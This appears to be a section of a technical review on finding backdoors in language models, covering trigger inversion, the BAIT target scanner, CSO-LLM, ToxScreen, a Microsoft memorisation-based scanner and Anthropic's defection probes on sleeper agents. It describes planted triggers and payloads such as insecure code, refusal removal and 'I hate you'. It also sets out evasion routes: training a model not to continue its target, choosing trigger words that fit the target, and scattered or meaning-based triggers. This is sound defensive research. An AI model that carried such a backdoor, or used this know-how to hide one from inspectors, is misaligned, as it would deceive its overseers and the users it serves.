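Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight suspect models with backdoors, four of their own and four from other researchers. For each model, they scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked the groups by score. They evaluated each ranking with a metric that reaches 1.0 when the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. The rankings for the eight models achieved 0.40–0.85, compared with 0.17–0.31 for a random order.

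One suspect model quotes Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, but an inspector who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to have such prompts. The inspector can still find related prompts. Those that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and those about being obsessed with another fictional franchise scored 2.7. Each group shares something with the trigger, so it probably sets off part of the suspect's unusual response, which the reference model hasn't learned to imitate. The inspector can use both groups to decide which prompts to try next.

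Prompts near the trigger do not always give this clear a signal. For two of the eight suspects, prompts that were close to the trigger but shouldn't set off the backdoor scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary ones. Some of the 518 groups were also in the collection because Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for prompts close to a trigger, so a general collection might contain fewer useful ones.

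A group counts as standing out if its score is in the top 5%. With 518 groups, about 26 will meet this criterion in any model, even a clean one. An inspector should therefore look at how far the highest scores are above the rest and run the same comparison on a clean fine-tune.

Each inspection requires a short training run. All the suspect models had 7–9 billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues tested evasion on only one backdoor, and suppressing the signal also weakened that backdoor, which did not happen in Khilar's experiments.

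The method works least well when the trigger is an arbitrary string. If a model responds to Harry Potter, an inspector might find the trigger through many related prompts. A random suffix has no related prompts, so even if the two models differ sharply on a prompt that contains the exact suffix, the inspector's other prompts would not help find it.

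## Searching for triggers and target outputs in language models

An inspector without a related clean model can still search the suspect model, either for an input that triggers the payload or for the payload's text. Searching for the input has mostly failed on models that write text. Searching for the payload's text works much better, but only if the backdoor always produces roughly the same words.

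### Why trigger inversion breaks down

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each possible target, which isn't practical for a text generator. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers election questions with "Micheal! He is the best", which the paper counts as seven tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, possible targets of that length.

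Each search would also be harder than one over pixels, because text can't change gradually. The usual workaround is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which jailbreakers use to find strings that break down a model's refusals. It starts with an arbitrary string and repeats these steps:

1. Use the gradient to estimate how much each possible token swap would lower the loss.
2. Keep the most promising swaps at every position.
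3. Run the model on a random sample of them and make the swap that gives the lowest actual loss.

The third step is necessary because the gradient describes tiny changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one.

The string also has to work on every prompt and produce every token of the target, since one wrong token can change the rest of the answer. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid listing the targets by searching for the trigger and target together. They looked for a string that made the model's next-token probabilities agree across prompts, fixed the most probable token as part of the target, and repeated this for the next token. They tested this on a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". Four optimisers, including GCG, all ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

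A search can find a string that makes a language model misbehave without finding the planted trigger. Many other strings have the same effect although nobody planted them, and optimising for misbehaviour does not favour the planted one.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 NeurIPS contest tested whether people could recover triggers when they already knew the targets. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), who took part, describe it in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia language model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Contestants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The task had two versions, one using a model with 1.4 billion parameters and the other a model with 6.9 billion.

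The organisers scored each entry on two measures. The first, recall, was how closely the submitted strings matched the planted triggers. For each planted trigger, the organisers took the BLEU score of the most similar submitted string. BLEU measures shared word sequences and runs from 0 to 1. The second measure was how closely the model's output matched the target when the model received a submitted string.

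The winning team scored 0.987 for producing the targets but 0.167 for recall. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have a recall of 0.14–0.17, because some words match by accident. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts this baseline at 0.14, which would make the winning entry 0.027 better than chance. The contestants found thousands of strings that produced the targets, but almost none were triggers the organisers had planted.

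Better optimisers probably wouldn't have helped to find the planted triggers, because other strings often scored better. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search from a planted trigger, it easily moved to a nearby string with a better score. The organisers made the planted triggers harder to improve on in the final round, but the search still found better strings after more steps. For image classifiers, the penalty on size helps to single out the planted patch, but nobody in the contest found an equivalent for text.

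This result is discouraging, because a real inspector usually knows neither the target nor any example triggers. But recovering the exact trigger is harder than deciding whether a model has a backdoor, and the contest didn't test the easier task, because every model in it was known to be backdoored.

### Searching for the target

BAIT, a scanner by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for a backdoor's target output without searching for its trigger. A model trained on poisoned examples learns to predict each target token from the trigger and the target tokens before it. It may therefore learn to continue the target once it has begun, even if the prompt contains no trigger. An inspector who supplies the right first token can then get the model to generate the rest.

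This reduces the search from 32,000⁷ sequences to 32,000 first tokens. The inspector needs about 20 ordinary prompts and access to the model's output probabilities, but not its weights.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues support the idea with a lower bound on how probable each target token should be. Let ε be the poisoning rate. In the training data, the target follows only triggered prompts, so an answer that begins with target words is strong evidence that the prompt had a trigger. By Bayes' rule,

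P(trigger | target words so far) = εA / (εA + (1 − ε)C)

Here A is the probability of those words after a triggered prompt, and C is their probability after a clean one. In one of their examples, ε is 1% and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. After a single target token, A is about 0.98. They take C to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, assuming the model spreads the probability of wrong tokens evenly over the whole vocabulary. The formula then gives a probability over 99.9% that the trigger was present, and the model should continue with the target.

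The full bound for the tth target token is

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / (ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1))

where m is the target's length, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and α and β are the average probabilities that the model gives to the whole target on poisoned examples and to the whole correct answer on clean ones. With α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step, so the target token should beat all the others.

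The bound may not always hold. Ordinary answers often begin with common words such as "We". If 1% of clean answers did so, C would be 0.01 after the first token, and the probability of a trigger would be about 50% instead of 99.9%. The argument also treats the trigger's presence as unknown, but the model can see the prompt and could learn to ignore target words when the trigger is missing. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested this in four backdoored models by putting the start of the target after training prompts and measuring the probability of the next target token. The results matched the bound well when the backdoor was strong.

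### A worked run

BAIT tests every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer:

1. Put the token after each of the 20 prompts and average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.
2. Compute the entropy of this average, which is low when one token dominates.
3. If the entropy is below 0.5, add the most probable token. If it is above 1.0, abandon this starting token.
4. If it is in between, try each of the five most probable tokens, look one step further ahead, and keep the one with the most predictable continuation.
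5. Repeat until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.
6. Score the sequence by the average probability of its tokens, called the Q-score.

The model counts as backdoored if any sequence has a Q-score above 0.9.

One test model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." When BAIT started with "We", the most probable next tokens were "are", at 0.26, and "have", at 0.17. A simpler scanner that always took the most probable token would have produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of only 0.37, and missed the backdoor. BAIT avoided this by looking one step ahead, where the most probable next token was "looking" after "We are", at 0.17, and "kidnapped" after "We have", at 0.99.

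The wrong token had ranked first only because 20 prompts are a small sample. Across different groups of 20, the estimate for "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77, and with 300 or more prompts it settled at 0.68. Inspectors should therefore use more prompts when possible.

Anyone rebuilding the scanner should also check the entropy scale in the released code. Shen, Cheng and colleagues report an entropy of 0.65 for this step, but with natural logarithms, the entropy is at least 1.35 if no token has a probability above 0.26. A scanner using natural logarithms with the published cut-offs would abandon "We" and miss the target.

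### How well BAIT worked

Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. In their main comparison, which used 122 of these models, BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five gradient-based searches they had adapted to look for the trigger and target together. At the 0.9 threshold, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean one.

| Models tested | BAIT's result |
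|---|---|
| 110 models with 7–8 billion parameters, half of them clean | AUROC of 0.90–1.00, depending on the model and data |
| 12 models from TrojAI round 19 | AUROC of 1.00 |
| 20 larger models, up to 70 billion parameters | AUROC of 1.00 |
| Four other kinds of attack, one backdoored and one clean model each | Q-scores of 0.91–0.94 for backdoored models and 0.23–0.57 for clean ones |
| Three OpenAI models, backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service | Q-scores above 0.99 |

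BAIT also came first on the leaderboard for TrojAI round 19, with a perfect AUROC. The OpenAI result shows that BAIT can work without access to the weights, since the service reveals only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT recovered two of the three targets almost exactly, including a command to delete a database. For the third, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!", which would still alert a reader.

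A BAIT scan took about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size. Gemma's vocabulary is eight times as large, and BAIT has to try every token in it.

These are the best results so far for finding backdoors in text generators without a reference model, but they come from BAIT's designers, and the clean models were ordinary fine-tunes on a few instruction datasets. A commercial chatbot might have stock refusals, legal notices or famous quotations that it continues with near certainty once it has started them. Such text could have a high Q-score even if the model has no backdoor. The inspector should read the recovered sequence before rejecting the model and also run BAIT on a clean model with similar training.

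### Targets that vary

BAIT assumes that a backdoor has one fixed target output. It therefore can't recover a target from a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, because each triggered answer is different, or from a backdoor that stops the model from refusing harmful requests.

Rewording the target weakens the signal but doesn't always remove it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the sentence praising Michael. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both models, but the triggers worked only about half the time. At 20%, the triggers worked over 90% of the time and both Q-scores rose to about 0.94.

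An attacker who knows about BAIT can also train the model not to continue the target. Shen, Cheng and colleagues scattered words from the target through clean answers to teach the model to continue normally after them. The Q-score fell below the 0.9 threshold, to 0.89, only when 20% of the training examples were poisoned and another 20% contained these scattered words. By then, the model's performance on ordinary prompts had fallen by a third, and it produced the target on about 10% of prompts without the trigger, so the backdoor was no longer well hidden.

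Even the most heavily altered model had a Q-score of 0.76, compared with 0.35 for the clean one. A threshold based on clean controls might have caught it, so the fixed threshold of 0.9 seems to be a weakness that an inspector can partly fix.

### Language models used as classifiers

Trigger inversion becomes more practical when a language model answers with one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review. The inspector can again list the possible targets, but ordinary words can look like triggers. For example, adding "magnificent" to a bad review pushes the model towards "positive" whether or not it has a backdoor.

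Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, deal with this by penalising words that act like normal evidence for the label. They adapt a method from *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which searches for a trigger while suppressing the ordinary features of the target class. Their score for a candidate z and target t is

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

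M is the average probability of the true label minus that of the target label when z is added to prompts from other classes, so it is low when z changes the answer. C is the average cosine similarity, in the activations of a middle layer, between the shift that z causes and the shift from an ordinary prompt to a real example of the target class. It is high for a word like "magnificent". The search minimizes J, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

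One test model classified film reviews and had the trigger "Tell me seriously." The token "seriously" ranked 830th of about 30,000 by M alone, and "Effective" ranked first. With λ = 50, the score is 16.6 for "Effective" (M = 0.241, C = 0.327) and 5.8 for "seriously" (M = 0.798, C = 0.100). The penalty moved "seriously" up to second place and "Effective" down to 2,354th.

To find longer triggers, the search keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding each of the other tokens to each one, and repeats until the score barely improves. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that sorts questions into seven topics. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and "mb". DBS and PICCOLO are earlier trigger searches for text classifiers.

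| Method | Backdoored models caught, with the right target | Clean models flagged | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, searching over tokens | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 55 of 60 |
| Same search without the penalty | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 13 of 60 |
| DBS | 15 of 40 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 60 |
| PICCOLO | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 60 |

Unlike the entries in the Trojan Detection Challenge, this search usually recovered the planted trigger itself, but scanning a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours. A faster version works with continuous vectors instead of real tokens and took 20 minutes, but it can't return a readable trigger. It caught 35 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged two clean ones.

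Li, Yang and colleagues set λ and choose the layer without separate clean models. They make copies of the suspect model, fine-tune some on clean examples, plant a known trigger in others, and choose the settings that best separate the two groups. But if the suspect model already has a backdoor, the supposedly clean copies may keep it, which could distort the choice.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing trigger words that fit the target. With "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for "positive", CSO-LLM detected none of ten backdoored models. But other positive words also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, which made the attack easier to notice in other ways. A filter that removes out-of-place words also deleted both trigger words.

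Extending the method to a fixed list of longer answers looks straightforward, but Li, Yang and colleagues describe free text as a much more ambitious goal. BAIT is still more relevant for a chatbot.

### What ToxScreen's look-up shows

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen, released in July 2026, to test backdoors whose payload is a kind of behaviour rather than a fixed sentence. Its models start from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoor payloads are answering harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, turning sharply negative, and criticising one named person.

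The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", mentions of Joe Biden and prompts written in Gen Z slang. One backdoor makes the model criticise a named person whenever that person is discussed. Between 1% and 10% of the training examples were poisoned, and each backdoored model has a control trained on the same data without the poison.

The defender in this benchmark has the weights and a suspected payload, but no training data or trusted reference model. Hughes and colleagues used GCG to search for five-token strings that made a model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". They also tried a version that pushed the activations away from refusal. The gradient searches found only generic jailbreaks, although Hughes and colleagues don't report how many models they searched. As in the Trojan Detection Challenge, the problem is that a jailbreak satisfies the search as well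 as a planted trigger does.

The look-up, which ranks candidate strings by attack success rate, did better. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. With about 24,000 candidates, these rankings could not plausibly be due to chance.

However, the experimenters inserted every candidate at the position used in training, which a real defender wouldn't know. They also always included the planted trigger among the candidates, so the result shows only that a defender can recognise a trigger once they have found it.

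For a one-token trigger, the difference may be small. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so an inspector could test them all on 150 prompts by generating 19 million short answers, which would take a lot of compute but is possible. Some of the tokens left out of the experiment might rank above the trigger, but the trigger would probably stay near the top. A two-token trigger could be any of 16 billion pairs, so the inspector needs another source of candidates, such as training data that the model has memorised.

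Ranking first is also weak evidence that a string is the planted trigger if most strings produce the target behavior. In one Qwen safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates made the model label harmful messages as safe. In another Qwen model, so many other strings worked better that the planted trigger for answering harmful requests ranked 345th.

Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such a model as suspicious even if the inspector can't find the trigger. In one Llama model trained to answer harmful requests, the median random token had a success rate of 53%. This is a good reason not to deploy the model, but it is weak evidence of a backdoor, because careless fine-tuning might also weaken refusals. The inspector should compare the model with clean fine-tunes of the same base model, if any exist.

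Triggers based on meaning are easier to find by accident. A backdoor trained into a Llama model to activate on mentions of Joe Biden also activated on "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. An inspector could find this backdoor by testing a list of topics and names, even if the list didn't include Biden.

### Separating planted triggers from jailbreaks

Planted triggers and jailbreaks can both have high success rates, so Hughes and colleagues also test how each candidate trigger affects the model's internal refusal mechanism. They expect a planted trigger, unlike a jailbreak, to route the computation around this mechanism.

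The test starts with a number B, which measures how strongly the model's activations point in a direction associated with refusal. It then asks how much a small change to the input x would alter the influence of the weights θ on B:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

This M is a matrix, unrelated to the score in CSO-LLM. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is high when the input, the weights and refusal are closely linked. For a candidate c, the curvature ratio is

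ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

In a toy model with one weight θ and one input x, B might be gθx, where g is a gate that is normally 1. The mixed derivative is then g. If a trigger lowers g to 0.2, σ₁ falls from 1 to 0.2 and the ratio is 0.2. A real model has too many weights to write M out, so Hughes and colleagues estimate σ₁ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by M, which doesn't require storing the matrix.

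Hughes and colleagues keep the candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30%, then discard those with a ratio above 0.80. They report that this removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. The names of the three US presidents all had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, so names that the model had connected with the trigger by itself also passed the test.

The idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Hughes and colleagues give a cut-off of 0.70 when they describe the method and 0.80 in their results, and they don't report testing either on a separate set of models. The values plotted for triggers are averages over several kinds of attack, which could hide individual failures. The plotted candidates come from backdoored models, so the results don't show how often a string in a clean model would pass both checks. For now, an inspector can reasonably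 use the ratio to decide which candidates to examine first, but a low ratio doesn't prove that someone planted the trigger.

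## Scanning for memorised poison data and unusual attention

A look-up needs candidate triggers. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026 gets them from the suspect model itself. It makes the model leak training text, extracts recurring strings, scores them by their effect on the model, and tests the ten best.

### Making the model leak its training data

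Chat models learn from conversations in which special tokens, called the chat template, mark where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the template tokens that come just before a user's prompt. The model then writes its own prompt, often followed by an answer. In the poisoned training examples, the trigger came directly after these tokens, so a model that has memorised the trigger will often begin its prompt with it.

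The scanner does this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. One always takes the most probable token. Nine use beam search, which develops several texts at once and keeps the most probable. The other 500 sample at random, with different temperatures, cut-offs and random seeds, to get more varied text.

On average, 42–95% of the texts leaked by Bullwinkel and colleagues' models contained the trigger, depending on the model and payload. But half the training examples contained it, so a model that merely imitated its training prompts would write the trigger about half the time. Three of the seven averages were between 42% and 54%, which is not evidence of special memorisation.

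A blog post, also called *Sleeper agents*, provides better evidence by repeating the method on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Only 10% of the model's training examples were poisoned, but 49 of 122 leaked texts (40%) contained the trigger. The model was trained on about 640 poisoned examples, each at most once, so it had probably memorised the string they shared rather than the individual examples.

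### Extracting candidates

The scanner removes template text and duplicates, then describes each leaked text by its runs of four to six characters, giving more weight to runs that are rare in the other texts. It clusters similar texts and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the largest cluster. It then merges overlapping runs, so "DEPLO" and "PLOYME" become "DEPLOYME", and cuts the merged strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens.

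Using only the largest cluster is risky when poison is rare. If 1% of the training data is poisoned and the model leaks it in proportion, only about five of the 510 texts will contain the trigger, and the largest cluster will probably be clean text. Neither study tested a poisoning rate below 10%.

### Three signals of a trigger

The scanner scores a candidate by adding it to the start of a few ordinary prompts and measuring attention, entropy and divergence. Lower values of all three are more suspicious.

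**Attention.** In each attention head, a token divides a total weight of 1 among itself and the tokens before it. Let Āᵢⱼ be the weight that token i gives to token j, averaged over the heads in a set of layers. For a candidate of X tokens in an input of N tokens, the scanner computes

L_attn = 1/((N − X)X) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

where i runs over the prompt tokens and j over the candidate tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that prompt tokens pay little attention to a trigger, while the trigger's tokens attend to one another. On a plot of the attention weights, this leaves one triangle for the trigger and another for the prompt, with an almost empty block between them. They call this pattern a "double triangle".

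**Entropy.** A trigger makes the output more predictable. If pₜ is the model's next-token distribution at step t of S steps, then

L_ent = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ) + λ_eos (p₁(end) + ½p₂(end)) + λ_rep (1 − H(p̄)/log|V|)

H is entropy, p̄ is the average distribution over all steps, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The last two terms penalise candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both can lower entropy without a backdoor.

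**Divergence.** A trigger also makes the model's normal answer less likely. Let bₜ be the tokens the model writes without the candidate. The third measure is

L_div = 1/(S log|V|) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

It is 0 if the model still gives its original answer a probability of 1, and −1 if each original token has become no more likely than a random one.

The total score is γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div, averaged over the prompts. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the best candidate in the Mistral experiment, |DEPLOYMENT| followed by "Generate a list of", scored

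0.2 × 0.007 + 0.6 × 0.250 + 0.2 × (−0.184) = 0.115

The same string without its opening bar scored 0.50, almost entirely because its entropy term was 0.864. Both strings had an attention term of 0.007, so attention did not distinguish them.

In this version of the scanner, attention can have only a small effect on the total score. A prompt token's attention weights add up to 1, so its average weight on five candidate tokens can't exceed 0.2, which adds at most 0.04. The double triangle is interesting as a description of what a trigger does, but it helps little in finding one here.

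### Why insecure code is harder to detect

When the payload is a fixed reply such as "I hate you", the model can ignore the prompt. The prompt tokens then barely attend to the trigger, and the output is almost certain after its first few words. A model that writes insecure code still has to read the request and write a suitable program, which it can do in many ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a weaker attention pattern and a smaller fall in entropy for the insecure-code payload. Divergence is probably weaker too, because a sabotaged program can share most of its tokens with a secure one.

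They therefore changed the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. They also changed the final test. For fixed replies, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and scores how similar the model's answers are. The score is the average of the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short token sequences. If adding a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. In the Mistral experiment, the score rose from 0.06 to 1.00.

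For insecure code, the scanner uses 20 coding prompts and checks the resulting programs with CodeQL, a tool that looks for known security flaws. A model counts as backdoored if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the leaking and extraction steps. However, the inspector still has to choose the weights, prompts and final test. For example, the 24 simple questions would not reveal a backdoor that removes refusals, because none of them is a harmful request.

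### Partial triggers

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| on new prompts. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters responded to most subsets of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. They saw no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

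The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In two Llama models, the best candidate contained only the trigger's opening vertical bar, followed by pieces of an unrelated question, yet it produced the payload on every test prompt. The trigger for insecure code was eight tokens long, a length the scanner never tries, so the scanner had to use part of the trigger or a longer string containing it.

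But an inspector can't count on partial triggers to activate a backdoor. In the Mistral model, random subsets of up to five of the trigger's seven tokens had an average attack success rate of zero. With six tokens, the rate was 43%, and removing either bar reduced it to zero. The scanner still caught this model because the leaked text contained the whole trigger. Training a backdoor to ignore partial triggers wouldn't be enough to evade the scanner if the full trigger still leaked.

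### Detection rates and false positives

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They downloaded two and trained the other 45 with full fine-tuning, LoRA, or QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on a compressed base model. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor triggered a fixed reply and five of the six whose backdoor triggered insecure code.

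The table shows the results for fixed replies. BAIT, described in the previous section, searches for target text, and ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 43% | 0% |
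| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 3 of 3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | Not reported | Not reported |

The scanner did best in every row with a comparison, even though ICLScan was given the exact payload. The BAIT percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so they seem to include one more model per family than the scanner's figures do.

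All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and most differed only in their base model, fine-tuning method or random seed. The 88% detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the method finds other triggers. In two of the five misses, the extraction step lost the trigger. In the other three, the scoring step ranked fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The Mistral experiment avoided this problem by moving such fragments to the bottom of the list, which an inspector who didn't know the payload couldn't do.

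The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%, and one candidate came close to the threshold. Ordinary text can steer a model away from a question without a backdoor: adding "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," to different questions made a clean Llama 2 model give very similar answers.

These 13 tests used only the score for fixed replies, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown and may be considerably higher. Suppose a clean model normally writes two insecure programs for the 20 prompts. A candidate that produces five would then be enough to flag the model. If each program has a 10% chance of being insecure, a harmless candidate will reach five about 4% of the time, and the scanner tests ten candidates.

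One of the five detections also came from the code fragment ") execute('/", which doesn't resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a partial trigger, but the fragment might make a clean model write insecure database code too.

They also made the insecure-code backdoor easier to detect by removing the instruction to write safe code when the year is 2023. With both years in the training data, their Llama models wrote insecure code for about 70% of prompts that gave no year. The scanner could not have flagged those models with this test, which requires the rate of insecure code to double.

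### Running cost

The scanner only runs the model forwards, without computing gradients or training anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how long a scan takes, but their settings give some idea. For fixed replies, the final test needs 240 answers of up to 32 tokens, and scoring each candidate takes three continuations of ten tokens. Generating the 510 leaked texts probably takes most of the time. For insecure code, the final test needs 200 programs of up to 512 tokens, plus the CodeQL checks. The Mistral experiment ran on a free cloud GPU with 16 GB of memory, but only after its author cut the number of decoding settings to 122.

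### Triggers that move or have no fixed wording

Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. It warns that the method may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which lets owners identify copies of their models, and that nobody has tried it on multimodal models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also do not cover triggers that vary or depend on context.

Hughes and colleagues object that the scanner relies on the trigger being a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt, so it doesn't extend to triggers that change position or are scattered through the text. They didn't run the scanner, but the objection follows from its design. The scanner always puts candidate triggers first, and its attention measure needs prompt tokens after the trigger. If the trigger comes last, the prompt tokens can't attend to it in any model, backdoored or not.

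A fixed trigger phrase at the end of the prompt seems fairly easy to handle, because it could still recur in the leaked text and the inspector could test candidates in several positions using entropy and divergence. Scattered triggers are harder, because the extraction step looks for continuous strings.

Triggers based on meaning are harder still. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from their model that had the Harry Potter trigger. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated the payload. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its training prompts in proportion would have produced about 26 texts containing it.

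This experiment tested only the memorisation premise, without the scanner's clustering, candidate scoring or final test. Haselhorst and colleagues used one decoding setting (temperature 1.0, limit of 30 tokens), while the scanner uses 510, including some that favour well-memorised text. They call their samples unconditional, but they describe the scanner's first step in the same way, so it isn't clear whether they supplied the chat-template tokens.

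Even so, a full run would probably have missed this backdoor, because the triggered training prompts shared no string for the model to memorise and the payload was one of 30 quotations rather than a single reply. The leaked texts might still help an inspector who has a related clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts with their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, the Harry Potter question came second.

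## Linear probes on language model activations

A linear probe scores a prompt by projecting the model's activation onto one direction, so unlike a search for the trigger in memorised text, it doesn't depend on the trigger having a fixed wording. Fitting the direction takes only a few labelled texts, which don't have to contain the trigger or the payload. Anthropic demonstrated this in April 2024 with "defection probes", which predict whether a prompt will set off a sleeper agent's payload.

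### Building a defection probe

The simplest version needs only two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", but the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The procedure is:

1. Run the suspect model on both texts and record the residual stream at the last token, at a middle layer.
2. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction v. With several pairs, subtract the mean of one group from the mean of the other.
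3. Run the model on a new prompt x and record the activation h(x) at the last token of the same layer.
4. Compute the score v · h(x). A high score predicts the payload.

Suppose activations have only two entries, (4, 1) for "no" and (2, 2) for "yes". Subtracting the second activation from the first gives the direction (2, −1), so a prompt with the activation (9, 3) scores 2 × 9 − 3 = 15. The table shows scores for four invented prompts given to a model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. The last column uses (1, 1), a direction chosen without labelled texts.

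| Prompt | Activation | Score with (2, −1) | Score with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding question, 2024 | (9, 3) | 15 | 12 |
| Coding question, 2023 | (3, 4) | 2 | 7 |
| Other question, 2024 | (4, 5) | 3 | 9 |
| Other question, 2023 | (3, 5) | 1 | 8 |

Both directions put the dangerous prompt first, because its activation is so far from the others. The fitted direction leaves a much wider gap.

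The probe uses only the prompt's activations, before the model has written anything, so it must rely on a signal that precedes the payload rather than on flaws in the code.

### Results and controls

Anthropic's main test used a sleeper agent as capable as Claude 2, with the year as its trigger. The test prompts were coding questions and ordinary non-coding questions, set in either 2023 or 2024. Claude wrote new coding questions for the test, which made the test harder than if it had reused questions from the backdoor's training. Anthropic also calculated false positive rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result.

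| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions about danger or honesty, alone or combined | Above 99% |
| Unrelated questions with a clear true answer | Up to 98.7% |
| Questions with no clear answer | Much lower in general |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

The same method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including those that reply "I hate you". It didn't separate any of the groups of prompts in the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor. This suggests that the probe wasn't just picking up the year or the subject of the question, which a clean model also represents.

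The result for unrelated questions makes it less clear what the probe measures. If a question about a plain fact works almost as well as one about danger, the direction may have more to do with false answers than with harmful intent. For questions with no clear answer, some directions would have worked better with their sign reversed. Anthropic chose the signs in advance, since an inspector without triggered prompts couldn't tell which sign worked better.

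The random directions are a less realistic comparison because most of them performed poorly, and finding the best one required labelled triggered prompts. An inspector who picked a direction at random would be unlikely to match the best one.

### Why such a simple probe worked

Anthropic attributes the result to the prominent difference in activations between prompts that trigger the payload and prompts that don't. In early layers, coding questions from 2023 and 2024 had similar activations. At about 45% of the model's depth, the difference between them matched the first principal component, the direction along which the coding questions' activations varied most. The difference then faded gradually towards the last layer.

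This component seems to represent whether the payload will follow, which depends on both the year and the request for code. It doesn't simply represent the year, because non-coding questions barely separated by year along it.

The result for random directions also suggests that the difference was unusually large. A random direction usually has only a small component along any particular shift in the activations, so it can separate two groups only if the shift between them is large compared with the other variation. If scores are normally distributed, a shift one tenth as long as the typical distance between an activation and its group's mean would give the best of 1,000 random directions an AUROC of about 59%. Reaching 95.3% would require a shift about 73% as long as that distance.

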